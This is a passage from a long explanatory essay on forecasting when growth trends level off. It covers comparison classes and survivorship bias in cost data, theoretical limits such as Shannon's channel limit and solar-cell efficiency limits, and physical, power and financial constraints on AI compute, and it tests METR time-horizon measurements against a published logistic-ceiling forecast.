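Newer work tests S-curves themselves across many technologies. *Universality and predictability of technology diffusion* (Wagenvoort, Lafond and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for forecasting any technology that follows an S-curve, and a measure of the method's accuracy. The paper's 90% range for solar in 2050 is 18 to 290 petawatt-hours a year, with a median of about 85, similar to all the useful energy people consume today. The top of the range is 16 times the bottom, or four doublings. The range for wind, 4 to 17 petawatt-hours, covers about two doublings. These forecasts are only for 2050, and growth could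 continue afterward.

### Forecasting from a comparison class

A forecaster can also ask how often similar trends have ended. The past cases that supply this base rate form the comparison class. Forecasters usually call it a reference class, but it is unrelated to the set of observers that goes by that name in the doomsday argument.

The forecaster first defines what counts as a trend and what counts as its end, such as two years of growth at less than half the earlier rate. The forecaster then lists every trend in the class that reached the present trend's age, finds the share that ended within the next n years, and adjusts that share for whatever makes the present case different. This measures how survival depends on age, which the Lindy effect only assumes.

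The cost studies do not record when each trend ended, so the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a forecaster wants to estimate the chance that a seven-year-old trend will end within two years, and finds 60 past trends that reached that age. For six of them, the records stop during those two years, while the trend is still growing. Of the other 54, nine (17%) ended within the two years. The estimate would be 15% if the six were counted as surviving and 25% if they were counted as ending.

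The forecaster might prefer a narrower class, such as computing technologies or trends that had already passed one announced limit.

| Comparison class (invented counts) | Trends followed for two years | Ended | Share | Share after adding ten average cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All technologies | 54 | 9 | 17% | 17% |
| Computing technologies | 12 | 1 | 8% | 12% |
| Trends past one announced limit | 5 | 0 | 0% | 11% |

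The classes are too small for the shares in the fourth column to establish that computing trends last longer or that trends past an announced limit almost never end. Even if both classes had the same 17% risk as the rest, there would be a 38% chance of seeing at most one ending in the twelve computing cases and a 40% chance of seeing none in the five cases past an announced limit. The last column therefore adds ten imaginary cases with the average risk to each class, which moves the estimates for small classes towards the overall rate. The choice of ten is a judgement. Sood and colleagues' step model similarly estimates a technology's typical wait from both its own record and those of other technologies.

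A forecaster using the class of trends that have passed an announced limit has to start counting when each trend passed its limit. A trend must survive until then to join the class, so the earlier years cannot contain an ending. It is also unclear whether membership should raise or lower the forecast. Passing the limit shows that the experts were too pessimistic, but the trend has also used up some of its room to grow.

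### Choosing a class for solar modules

A simpler question is whether a technology's cost fell over its whole record. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 series and found a statistically significant fall in 53. Someone trying to predict whether solar modules would get cheaper could get three quite different answers from the other 65 series.

| Comparison class | Series | Costs fell significantly | Share |
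|---|---|---|---|
| All other technologies | 65 | 52 | 80% |
| Other energy technologies | 9 | 3 | 33% |
| Computer and electronic hardware | 4 | 4 | 100% |

Solar modules supply energy, but manufacturers make most of them from silicon wafers, much as they make chips. A forecaster who classed them with oil, gas and nuclear power would have expected little progress, while one who classed them with transistors would have correctly expected costs to fall but overestimated how fast. The four hardware costs fell by 30% to 44% a year, against about 10% for solar modules. Apart from DNA sequencing, no cost outside hardware fell faster than about 11% a year.

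The best class for one question can therefore be wrong for another. A forecaster who chooses the class after seeing the answers can get almost any result. It is safer to choose several plausible classes beforehand and report the range of results.

### Which technologies enter the data

All these counts depend on which records exist. Nagy and colleagues included only technologies with at least ten unbroken years of cost and production figures, which excluded any that firms abandoned after six years. This matters little when forecasting a trend that is already ten years old, because the forecaster counts only trends that reached that age. But for a trend in its fourth year, the data omit many of the relevant failures.

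A worse problem arises when people stop keeping records because growth has stopped. Suppose 100 trends last seven years and 20 of them end within the next two. If records survive for 90% of the trends that continue but only half of those that end, a researcher will find 72 that continued and 10 that ended. The risk of ending will then appear to be 12% instead of 20%.

Records can also end for reasons unrelated to the technology. Of the 66 series Farmer and Lafond started with, 43 concern chemicals, and many of these end at the same time because the figures come from a book published in 1972. They therefore do not show what happened after the 1973 oil crisis raised the cost of raw materials for many of those chemicals.

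Farmer and Lafond then dropped the 13 series without a significant fall in cost, including crude oil and nuclear electricity. They reasonably wanted to study improving technologies, but they identified them from the full record, which a forecaster at the time would not have had. The accuracy they report therefore applies to technologies that did improve, and a forecaster choosing among new ones should expect more disappointments. They also repeated the analysis on random halves of the 53 remaining series and found the same pattern of errors. This shows that a few unusual series did not produce the result, but every half came from the same selected group.

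Sood and Tellis reduced the bias towards successful technologies by including every technology they could identify in each market, even those that lost to a rival. Their sample still leaves out technologies that never reached the market. Most such omissions make success look more common than it is, so counting endings in these data probably underestimates the risk that a new trend will end.

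## Limits known from outside the curve

A comparison class gives the average risk that a trend will end, which may have little to do with what will stop the present one. For a few quantities, theory gives the limit without any growth data, so engineers working on them can know from the start how far they have to go.

### The Shannon limit

Every radio link and telephone line adds random noise to the signal it carries. Senders protect their messages with error-correcting codes, which add extra digits in a pattern that lets the receiver find and repair mistakes. In 1948 the mathematician Claude Shannon proved a limit on what any code can achieve. For the simplest kind of noise it is

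R < W log₂(1 + S/N)

where R is the number of bits per second that can get through with almost no errors, W is the bandwidth (the range of frequencies the channel carries), S is the power of the signal and N is the power of the noise. For example, a line with a bandwidth of 3,400 hertz and a signal 1,000 times as strong as the noise can carry at most about 34,000 bits a second. Doubling the signal's power would add only 3,400.

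A rough geometric argument explains the limit. A message of n measurements is a point in n-dimensional space. Noise moves that point by about √(nN), so the receiver can reliably tell messages apart only if balls of that radius around them hardly overlap. All the received points lie inside a larger ball of radius √(n(S + N)). A ball's volume is proportional to the nth power of its radius, so at most about (1 + S/N)^(n/2) small balls fit inside the large one. Each measurement can therefore carry at most about ½ log₂(1 + S/N) bits. A channel of bandwidth W carries 2W independent measurements a second, which gives a limit of W log₂(1 + S/N) bits per second.

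Shannon also proved that a long code chosen at random will almost certainly work at any rate below the limit. So engineers knew that no code could exceed the limit and that some codes could get arbitrarily close to it.

The same formula gives the minimum signal power needed for a given data rate and bandwidth. Engineers express the distance from that minimum in decibels, and about three decibels is a factor of two. *Channel Coding* (Costello and Forney, 2006) gives the distances in this table.

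| Method | Distance from the limit | Power used, as a multiple of the minimum | Halvings of power left |
|---|---|---|---|
| No code | 7.8 decibels | 6.0 | 2.6 |
| NASA's standard code of the 1970s | 2.5 decibels | 1.8 | 0.8 |
| Turbo codes, 1993 | 0.7 decibels | 1.2 | 0.2 |
| Best simulated code by 2006 | 0.04 decibels | 1.01 | 0.01 |

An engineer could have calculated the 7.8 decibels in 1948. The limit was also a better guide than experts' impressions of their own field. At a workshop in Florida in 1971, the coding theorist Ned Weldon gave what became known as the "coding is dead" talk. The best practical codes then saved about 6 decibels, and the theoretical maximum, with unlimited bandwidth, was 11.2, so engineers could still hope to cut the power by another factor of about three.

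When Claude Berrou and two colleagues presented turbo codes in 1993, many researchers thought they must have made a 3-decibel error. Shannon's theorem had shown 45 years earlier that such a result was possible, but not when anyone would achieve it. A receiver that checks every possible message of k bits has to make 2^k comparisons, so most of the codes Shannon proved to exist were useless in practice. By 1962 Robert Gallager had invented the family of codes that later came closest to the limit, but they were too complex for the electronics of the time, and researchers largely forgot them for more than 30 years.

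### The limit on solar cells

In 1961 William Shockley and Hans-Joachim Queisser calculated the highest possible efficiency of a solar cell with one junction, the boundary where the cell separates electric charges. The band gap of the cell's material is the minimum energy a photon, or particle of light, needs to be absorbed. Photons with less energy pass through, which loses about 19% of the energy in sunlight in a silicon cell. Those with more lose the excess as heat, which takes another 33% and leaves 48%. Anything that absorbs light must also emit some, which further reduces the power a cell can deliver. The maximum efficiency is then about 32% for silicon and 33.7% for a material with the ideal band gap.

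Shockley and Queisser calculated a limit of 30%. Later researchers raised it by using the measured spectrum of sunlight and assuming a mirror behind the cell. The original calculation also left out Auger recombination, a loss in silicon that occurs when an electron gives its energy to another electron instead of emitting light. *Perovskite/silicon tandem solar cells* (2020) uses a limit of 29.4% that accounts for this loss. Kostylyov, Sachenko and colleagues (2024), in *Characterization and optimization of high-efficiency crystalline silicon solar cells*, report that many groups have calculated limits within a few tenths of a percentage point of 29.5%.

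The first silicon cell, in 1941, had an efficiency below 1% (Green, 2009, *The path to 25% silicon solar cell efficiency*). Silicon cells first reached 25% in 1999 (Ballif, Haug and colleagues, 2022, *Status and perspectives of crystalline-silicon photovoltaics in research and industry*). The latest record is 28.29%, set by the Chinese manufacturer LONGi (PV Tech, *LONGi unveils HIBC solar cell with 28.29% conversion efficiency*).

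| Date | Best silicon cell | Share of the 29.4% limit | Percentage points left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1941 | Below 1% | Below 4% | More than 28 |
| 1999 | 25% | 85% | 4.4 |
| 2015 | 25.6% | 87% | 3.8 |
| 2024 | 27.3% | 93% | 2.1 |
| September 2026 | 28.29% | 96% | 1.1 |

Record efficiency rose by just 0.6 points from 1999 to 2015, then by 2.7 points in the next 11 years. Someone who looked only at the records from the first period might have put the ceiling at about 26%. *Towards the efficiency limits of silicon solar cells* (2015) correctly found about three points of room for improvement. It used a slightly lower limit of 28.7%, which included extra losses from the impurities that manufacturers add to silicon.

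The efficiency record for gallium arsenide cells was flat for even longer. It stayed at 25.1% from 1990 to 2007, although the theoretical limit was about 33.5%, and reached 26.4% by 2010. *Photonic Design* (2013) uses the theory to explain the gap. A cell can approach the limit only if it also emits light very well, like an LED, because any process that wastes captured energy without producing light lowers the cell's voltage. The theory thus showed that the cells could still improve and which losses to reduce.

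### When a theoretical limit applies

A theoretical limit gives the correct remaining distance only if it applies to the quantity being measured. pv magazine's *All solar cell efficiencies at a glance* (2026) reports three figures that people might call the efficiency of silicon: 28.1% for a cell measured with its edges covered, 27.8% for another cell measured over its whole area, and 26.4% for a complete panel. The 29.4% limit leaves out losses at edges and in wiring, so panels may level off well below it.

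The theory's assumptions also have to hold. A tandem cell stacks two junctions with different band gaps. The upper one uses high-energy photons with less waste, and the lower one catches many of the rest. In July 2026 LONGi (2026) announced a tandem cell with an efficiency of 35.5%, above the 33.7% limit for a single junction. Shockley and Queisser's calculation is still correct, but it assumes a single junction.

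Telephone modems got past their limit in a similar way, through a change in the channel to which Shannon's theorem applied. The V.34 standard of 1994, which Costello and Forney call the "ultimate modem standard", eventually reached 33,600 bits a second. Its designers treated the whole telephone connection as a noisy channel. Four years later a new standard gave users direct access to the network's digital backbone, which carried 56,000 or 64,000 bits a second.

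Theory often also gives a limit for the technique that gets around the first limit. In ordinary sunlight, a solar cell with one junction can convert at most 33.7% of the energy it receives, but two junctions can reach about 43% and an unlimited number about 68%. A forecaster who considered adding junctions could have calculated these higher limits and avoided the mistake of expecting all solar cells to stop at 33.7%. The experts who announced limits for optical lithography had no such theory for lens size or factory quality.

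### Outer bounds and binding limits

An outer bound is a level that growth cannot exceed, while the binding limit is whatever stops growth first. Unusually, the two almost coincide for error-correcting codes, since engineers have come within 1% of the minimum power.

Cost has been the binding limit for solar panels on sale. Ballif and colleagues estimate that the most common type of panel sold in 2021 had an average efficiency of 20%. Panels above 22% could cost two to three times as much, so manufacturers sold them mainly for places where space was scarce. The physical limit was more than nine percentage points above the 2021 average, but few customers would pay for panels closer to it. This kind of limit can move quickly. PV Tech reports that LONGi now mass-produces panels with the technology behind its record cell.

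An outer bound is most informative when growth is already close to it. The record single-junction silicon cell is at 96% of its limit, so nobody can expect a future cell of this type to be even 5% more efficient. When growth is still far below the bound, cost, demand, regulation or a shortage of inputs may stop it long before it gets there.

### The final size of an epidemic

*The Sigmoids Won't Save You* suggests that a forecaster who understands how an epidemic works can predict its course from how fast the disease spreads, how soon people recover and how many can catch it. The simplest theory does give a ceiling. Let R₀ be the average number of people whom one patient infects when everyone else can still catch the disease, and let z be the share of the population that eventually catches it. If people mix at random, the average person meets R₀z infectious contacts over the whole epidemic,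 and the chance of meeting none is e^(−R₀z). The people who escape make up a share 1 − z, so

1 − z = e^(−R₀z)

Solving this gives the final size, but R₀ is hard to learn early. Case counts show the growth rate, r, which can be the same whether patients infect a few people quickly or many people slowly. In this model R₀ = 1 + rD, where D is the average time a patient is infectious. The table shows three diseases whose cases all grow at a rate of 10% a day.

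| Infectious period | R₀ | Share eventually infected |
|---|---|---|
| 2 days | 1.2 | 31% |
| 5 days | 1.5 | 58% |
| 10 days | 2.0 | 80% |

Early case counts would be the same for all three. Doctors can measure the infectious period by following individual patients, and this reveals the limit, which curve fitting cannot do. For a new disease, though, governments need to decide what to do before the results of such studies arrive.

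The forecast is also most sensitive to R₀ when R₀ is only slightly above 1, where control measures tend to push it. Raising R₀ from 1.1 to 1.5 increases the final size from 18% to 58%, while raising it from 3 to 4 increases it only from 94% to 98%. The final size changes again if people cut their contacts in response to the epidemic. The population size remains an upper bound, but the actual limit depends partly on how people respond to the forecast.

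### Physical limits on AI

Physics limits how much computing AI can do with a given amount of energy. Under Landauer's limit, erasing one bit of information at temperature T releases at least k_B T ln 2 of heat, where k_B is Boltzmann's constant. At room temperature, this allows about 3 × 10²⁰ erasures per joule. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) assumes ten erasures for each arithmetic operation, which gives a maximum of 3 × 10¹⁹ operations per joule. Chips at the time performed about 10¹³ operations per joule, so their efficiency could improve by a factor of about three million, or between 21 and 22 doublings, before reaching that maximum.

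*AI energy use*, by the research group Epoch AI, estimates that the energy efficiency of AI hardware improves by about 40% a year. At that pace, it would reach Landauer's limit in about 44 years. The current type of chip can improve only by a factor of about 200, which would take 16 years. But Landauer's limit does not apply to reversible computing, which avoids erasing bits.

Forethought, a research organisation, combines such estimates into a limit on effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for improvements in software. If a better program gets the same result with half as much computing, effective compute doubles.

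| Source of growth | Estimated room | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Software | A factor of 10¹², with a range from 10⁹ to 10¹⁵ | Training can become far more efficient than human learning |
| Chip technology | 200 with the current type of chip, about 10⁶ near Landauer's limit | Ten erasures per operation, no reversible computing |
| Chip production on Earth | About 10⁵ | AI's share of electricity grows 100-fold, and solar power multiplies the energy supply by 3,000 |
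| Chip production using all the Sun's energy | A further 10⁹ | Solar collectors in space capture all of it |

Software and chips together give a factor of about 10¹⁸, and adding production on Earth brings it to 10²³, or 76 doublings. These are outer bounds, because Forethought's note, which it calls rough, leaves out regulation, diminishing returns and other constraints that could slow progress much earlier.

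Only the energy limit on chips resembles Shannon's. The software limit is estimated in two steps, neither of which rests on a theorem. The first compares AI training with human learning. A person learns over a lifetime using about 10²⁴ operations, and Forethought assumed that GPT-6, then a future model, would need 10²⁹ for its training. If each operation were equally useful, software could improve by a factor of 10⁵ just to match the brain. Forethought then multiplies this by 10⁴ to 10¹⁰, because people study for only a small part of their lives and evolution is unlikely to have found the best possible learning method. If the model had needed only 10²⁷ operations, the whole range would be a hundred times lower.

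The figure for chip production may also need lowering. Forethought assumed that AI chips used 0.1% to 0.3% of the world's electricity. Epoch AI puts the capacity of AI data centres at about 30 gigawatts at the end of 2025, which would be nearly 1% of the world's electricity if they ran constantly. So AI has either used up some of its room to grow or had less to begin with.

### Power, chips, money and data

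Several inputs are likely to become scarce long before computing reaches these physical limits. In 2024, Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* concluded that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations would probably be possible by 2030, with power likely to be the first constraint and chip production the next. Such a run would use about 10,000 times the computing used for GPT-4, according to The Decoder. The study estimated that 1 to 5 gigawatts could be available for a run at one site and 2 to 45 for a run spread over several.

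The outlook for power has since improved somewhat. Epoch AI and EPRI, a research institute for the electricity industry, later forecast that the largest training runs in 2030 would draw 4 to 16 gigawatts. Epoch AI has also described how a company could spread a 10-gigawatt run over a dozen sites, and argued in December 2025 that power was less of a bottleneck than people thought. The power capacity of the largest single data centre has doubled every ten months since mid-2024.

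But this pace cannot last long. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If total computing power grows at that rate and energy efficiency improves by 40% a year, AI's power use will grow about 1.8-fold a year. Starting from 30 gigawatts, it would match the world's current average electricity use, roughly 3,500 gigawatts, by about 2034. Growth in AI's power use must slow before then unless the world's electricity supply expands enormously.

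A single company can still grow faster than the total by taking a larger share. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20% to 30% of AI computing power in 2025, so they could have grown three- to fivefold without any new chips. Like the unused space on Moore's chips, that source of growth will run out.

Money may run short sooner than electricity. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* reports that OpenAI's president testified the company would spend $50 billion on computing in 2026, three times as much as in 2025. If that spending tripled every year, it would reach $1.35 trillion in 2029, around 1% of world economic output, and nine times that in 2031. The company's forecasts imply slower growth, since reaching 12 gigawatts by the end of 2027 would mean growing 2.5-fold a year, down from threefold a year between 2023 and 2025.

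Larger projects also take longer to build. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* notes that xAI finished its Colossus data centre in 122 days, but one to two years is more typical for that scale, and Meta's much larger Hyperion site has a lead time of four to five years. A company that must commit money that far ahead needs more confidence in future demand.

Evidence about data is thinner. *Since the end of (very weak) training scaling laws*, a comment on an online forum, expects models in 2031 to use 200 to 400 times as much computing as those in use when it was written, or as little as a third of that if investors lose confidence. By a common rule of thumb, training data should grow with the square root of computing, so a 200- to 400-fold increase would require 14 to 20 times as much data. According to the comment, text is plausibly already running short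 for 2026 levels of computing, and the shortage will likely be severe by 2028 to 2030. But researchers have repeatedly found ways to generate other training data, so a shortage of text would limit one technique. Nobody has calculated how much growth the substitutes could support.

Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* (2025) found that growth in computing, investment, data, hardware and energy could all continue until 2030. It listed a change in investor sentiment, tight regulation, and bottlenecks in the supply of chips or energy as the most likely causes of an earlier slowdown. The first two depend on people's decisions, and the timing of those decisions can't be calculated from data on chips or power plants.

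### Does any theory limit capability?

All these limits apply to the inputs of AI. Capability might level off while computing power is still growing, or keep rising after that growth stops. No known theorem limits capability the way Shannon's limits data rates, partly because capability is not a single quantity with an agreed unit. The scaling laws that relate a model's performance to its computing power come from experiments, and nobody fully understands why they work or knows whether they will continue to.

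Theory does set limits on particular tasks. Suppose the only way to find the best combination of yes-or-no choices is to check every combination. Each additional choice then doubles the work, so Forethought's entire 10¹²-fold improvement in software would allow only about 40 more choices. People who expect computational complexity to hold AI back can point to many important problems with no known fast method for finding the exact best answer.

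That argument is weaker when a good approximate answer will do, as with error-correcting codes. The original turbo code handled blocks of 65,536 bits, so a receiver that checked every possibility would have had to compare 2^65,536 messages. The decoder instead used an approximate method that needed far less computation and still came within 0.7 decibels of the limit. Complexity limits people as much as machines, so it is no reason to expect AI to stop at human level.

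*Exponential AI takeoff is a myth* argues that hardware is reaching its limits after 50 years of exponential growth and that algorithms will probably reach theirs too. It concedes that the computing needed for a given result had been falling exponentially with no sign of levelling off, and it does not derive a limit from any property of algorithms.

A better argument for a limit near human level is that a system that learns mainly by predicting human writing may have trouble learning what no human knows. This should matter most in fields where nobody can check an answer quickly. In games, by contrast, programs can learn from the results of their own play, and chess programs have gone far beyond the best human players.

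Those who see no limit on AI near human level note that the brain has to fit inside a skull, run on little energy and communicate through speech, while a data centre has none of these constraints. *But won't we run out of data*, from the website If Anyone Builds It, doubts that shortages of data, power or funding will stop AI, though it accepts that current techniques may stop yielding progress. It also notes that a human body runs on about 100 watts. At that rate, the 30 gigawatts available to AI at the end of 2025 would support 300 million people. Human-level thought is therefore possible with far less power than AI already has, although this does not show that engineers can match the brain's efficiency.

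People exist, so the physical ceiling on capability is at least at human level, and physics puts an outer bound on computing many doublings above present use. No theory fixes where capability will level off between the two. The difficulty of tasks may still limit what a very capable system can accomplish. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* finds it plausible that automating AI research would quickly produce systems far better than human experts, but less certain that such systems would transform technology within a couple of years, because a shortage of skilled workers may not be the main constraint. If experiments or construction are the bottleneck, technological progress could level off while the systems keep improving.

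## Measurements of AI progress

Theory leaves a very wide range between human level and the physical limits on computing, so forecasters have to judge how close AI is to levelling off from measurements of what AI systems can do now. In 2026, researchers used the same measurements to argue both that AI progress was already slowing down and that it was speeding up.

### How METR estimates a time horizon

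METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays software engineers, machine-learning specialists and cybersecurity experts to attempt self-contained tasks that a program can score. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times that successful people took. An AI system then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve that relates its chance of success, p, to the length of the task, t:

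ln(p/(1 − p)) = β(ln h − ln t)

Here h is the time horizon and β measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the right side is zero, so p is 50%. This is a logistic curve, but it describes one system's success on tasks of different lengths, not growth over time.

If β is 1, the odds of success are h/t. A system with a four-hour horizon has an 80% chance of success on a one-hour task (odds of 4 to 1) and a 20% chance on a 16-hour task (odds of 1 to 4).

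The time horizon measures the difficulty of tasks by how long they take people, not how long an AI system can work. AI systems usually finish the tasks much faster than people do. A system also doesn't succeed half the time on every task as long as its horizon. GPT-5, for example, has a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes. When METR gave it tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

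METR designed the measure to allow comparisons over many years. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that AI systems quickly reach top marks on most tests, and that scores on the harder tests that follow can't be compared with scores on the old ones. METR put tasks lasting a few seconds and tasks lasting eight hours on the same scale, so it could compare the earliest language models with much later ones. Unlike a percentage score, which stops at 100, this scale can extend to tasks that take a person a day, a year or a whole career.

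### Test saturation

METR's equation also shows why scores on an ordinary test follow an S-curve even when the ability behind them grows exponentially. Suppose every task in a test takes a person one hour, β is 1, and the time horizon doubles every four months.

| Month | Time horizon | Score on the test |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 minutes | 6% |
| 8 | 15 minutes | 20% |
| 16 | 1 hour | 50% |
| 24 | 4 hours | 80% |
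| 32 | 16 hours | 94% |
| 40 | 64 hours | 98% |

These scores lie exactly on a logistic curve. The time horizon grows exponentially, so ln h rises in a straight line, and the odds of success grow exponentially too. Fitting a curve to the scores would correctly give a ceiling of 100% and an inflection point at month 16, but neither is evidence about the ability, which is still doubling every four months.

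A time horizon has no maximum, but the tasks used to measure it have a maximum length. To show that a system's horizon is below 50 hours, for example, METR needs tasks the system fails. The set METR introduced in January 2026 had 228 tasks, of which only 31 took people eight hours or more. METR had timed people on just five of those 31 and estimated the times for the rest.

This explains the lopsided confidence interval for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which ran from 5.3 to 66 hours around an estimate of about 12. That range spans more than three and a half doublings. The system succeeded on many shorter tasks, which ruled out a low horizon, but few tasks were hard enough to rule out a high one.

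More long tasks would narrow such intervals. For the earlier Claude Opus 4.5, the upper end of the interval fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times when METR changed its task set and doubled the number of long tasks. But timing two people on each of 50 tasks lasting 32 hours would take 3,200 hours of skilled work. When METR added Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

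In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of claims about AI, objected that the tests looked exhausted only because METR required success half the time. He said the same tasks leave plenty of room for improvement at 80% or 95% success. He is right, though the extra room at 80% is modest. Mythos Preview had a horizon of about 16 hours at 50% success and 4 hours at 80%, a difference of two doublings, or about seven months of progress at the pace METR measured later that year.

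A much stricter success standard would leave more room but would be hard to measure. With β at 1, a system with a 16-hour horizon at 50% success has a horizon of about ten minutes at 99%. METR explains that measuring the 99% horizon would take many more short tasks, and that a few faulty tasks could badly distort the result.

### Ceilings for a given amount of computing

Scores on some tests level off below the maximum. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) studied how well a model can score on a test, given the amount of computing used in its initial training. The researchers used results from about 7,000 versions of models on six tests. For each amount of computing, they estimated the score that only the best 2% of models exceed, and fitted an S-curve to those scores.

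They then checked whether curves fitted to models from one period still held for models from the next. On four of the six tests, which covered knowledge and several kinds of reasoning, the share of newer models below the curve was within two percentage points of the intended 98%. The main exception was a test of difficult mathematics, where newer models kept exceeding the old curve. Scores on a test of following instructions also shifted somewhat at first.

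The difference is clearest for models of a fixed size. For models with 13 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), the estimated best score in mathematics rose from 3% at the start of the data to 94% at the end. On MMLU-Pro, which mostly tests knowledge, it rose from 15% to 52%, and larger models kept a clear advantage.

A stable curve therefore gives the score that developers can reach with current methods and a certain amount of computing. It does not show that AI is close to its limit on these tests, because developers can often score higher by using more computing. Zhang and colleagues add that a new kind of training could raise the whole curve. Such a change can be large. In mathematics, a forecaster who treated the early limit for small models as permanent would have missed almost all of the later improvement.

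### The plateau announced in 2024

In late 2024, news reports claimed that AI progress was levelling off because larger training runs were bringing smaller gains. The reports were mainly about pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict huge amounts of text. OpenAI had released its first reasoning model, o1-preview, in September 2024. Developers train reasoning models to work through a problem step by step before answering.

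Reasoning models then improved quickly. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl report in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that the longest time horizon rose from about 40 minutes in January 2025 to more than two hours in August. Over roughly the same period, the best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from over 100 fields, rose from about 5% to 25%. These gains came largely without bigger training runs.

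The reports may have been right about pre-training at the time, but they were wrong if they meant AI as a whole. Marcus makes a similar distinction about his earlier essay "Deep learning is hitting a wall", which he says was about the limits of scaling alone. He attributes much of recent progress to tools such as code interpreters and programs that check a model's work.

### A logistic curve for the time horizon

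*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, February 2026) made the most detailed argument that AI was approaching a ceiling. It fitted a logistic curve to METR's time horizons for 15 leading models, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. The curve's inflection point fell on 6 June 2025, eight months before the paper came out.

They also proposed an explanation for why growth had looked exponential. In their second model, the time horizon depends on two abilities:

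h = c × b × (1 + g × r)

Here b is the ability of the base model, r is the ability added by reasoning training, and c and g are constants. For models without reasoning, r is zero. Ge and colleagues assumed that b and r each follow a logistic curve. The curve for b had its inflection point on 21 November 2024, and the curve for r was due to reach its own on 6 June 2026.

They prove that the product of several equal S-curves that start one after another grows exponentially at first, slows as each curve levels off, and stops growing when the last one does. With two curves, for example, the proportional growth rate falls by half when the first levels off, and to almost nothing after the second does. On this view, continued exponential growth depends on new breakthroughs that add curves.

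Their paper compares five fits by mean squared error. The last column of the table gives the square root, which is the typical error in minutes.

| Fit | Mean squared error | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Single logistic curve | 27.37 | 5 minutes |
| Base and reasoning, each logistic | 203.69 | 14 minutes |
| METR's exponential | 339.93 | 18 minutes |
| Base and reasoning, each a flexible curve | 511.80 | 23 minutes |
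| Base and reasoning, each exponential | 2,874.67 | 54 minutes |

Ge and colleagues warn against reading too much into these figures. They tested every curve on the same data they had used to fit it, and their models have more adjustable values than METR's. They also acknowledge that comparing the errors is unfair because the methods minimised different quantities. They had not validated the assumption that the two abilities multiply, and they left out other sources of progress. They say they aimed to show that a plateau was plausible, not to prove that one was coming.

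The machine-learning conference ICML later accepted a version with a much firmer title, *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*. The goal stated in its abstract is still to show that existing forecasts are fragile.

### Errors in minutes and errors in proportion

The single logistic curve looks far better than METR's exponential mainly because the table measures errors in minutes. METR fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the time horizon, which gives a 10% error the same weight whether the horizon is one minute or three hours. Measuring errors in minutes gives nearly all the weight to the newest models, because their horizons are the longest.

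METR estimated 173 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and 5.4 minutes for the original GPT-4. Missing the first estimate by 10% adds about 20 to the mean squared error over 15 models, while missing the second by 100% adds only about 2.

The logistic curve underestimates GPT-4's time horizon by a factor of about 30. To match METR's estimates for 2025, the curve has to double every two and a half to three months in its early phase, so extending it back to March 2023 gives GPT-4 a time horizon of about ten seconds. This error barely affects the figures in the table, but it would count as about five doublings if the comparison used logarithms.

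Logarithms suit these data better because the uncertainty in METR's estimates is roughly proportional to their size. The 95% interval is 2.5 to 10.3 minutes for GPT-4 and 68 to 281 minutes for GPT-5. Both intervals run from about half the estimate to about double it. The interval for the latest estimate, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, is 81 to 411 minutes, so reducing the typical error from 18 minutes to five is very weak evidence for a curve.

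Another reason METR gives for not fitting a logistic curve is that small differences in early data can produce "wildly different asymptotes" (ceilings). Such fits also tend to put the inflection point close to the latest data, whether or not growth is about to slow.

### How the forecast turned out

METR estimated time horizons of 94 minutes for o3, released in April 2025, and 109 minutes for Grok 4, released that July. Ge and colleagues' curve has its inflection point between those releases, on 6 June, and levels off at twice its value on that date, or about three and a half hours.

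| System | Added by METR | Estimated time horizon | Multiple of the fitted ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | 2.9 hours | 0.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | 4.8 hours | 1.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours | 3.4 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | May 2026 | About 16 hours | 4.6 |
| Best public model, on new tasks | November 2026 | 27 hours | 7.7 |

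METR's estimate for Opus 4.5, published seven weeks before the preprint's date, was already above the curve's ceiling. That did not refute the curve, because the estimate's 95% interval began at 1.8 hours. The estimate for Opus 4.6, which METR added 11 days after the preprint's date, was a much bigger problem for the curve because even the lower end of its interval was well above three and a half hours.

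Changes to METR's tasks explain only a little of the difference. The task set introduced in January raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55%. If the ceiling were also raised by 55%, it would be a little over five hours, which is less than half the estimate for Opus 4.6 and about a fifth of the latest estimate.

The model with two S-curves took longer to fail because its forecast stayed close to METR's original trend until about July 2026. In that trend, the time horizon doubles every seven months from about one hour in early 2025, reaching roughly five hours by July 2026. The curve for reasoning would then be about halfway up, so the time horizon would double about once more and level off at very roughly ten hours. The latest measurements are more than twice that, and they are also above METR's original trend.

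These results refute the fitted ceilings, but they don't show that the time horizon has no ceiling. If it followed a logistic curve with a ceiling of 300 hours, its proportional growth rate would have fallen by only 9% at 27 hours, which would lengthen a doubling time of 3.6 months to about four. METR's estimates of the doubling time have differed by more than that when it changed its tasks.

Ge and colleagues' more general idea, that progress would level off without further breakthroughs, has not been refuted either, because the growth in 2026 may have come from such breakthroughs. But if any new source of growth can extend the curve, the model cannot predict when a plateau will come until somebody can say which sources remain.

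### How fast the time horizon is growing

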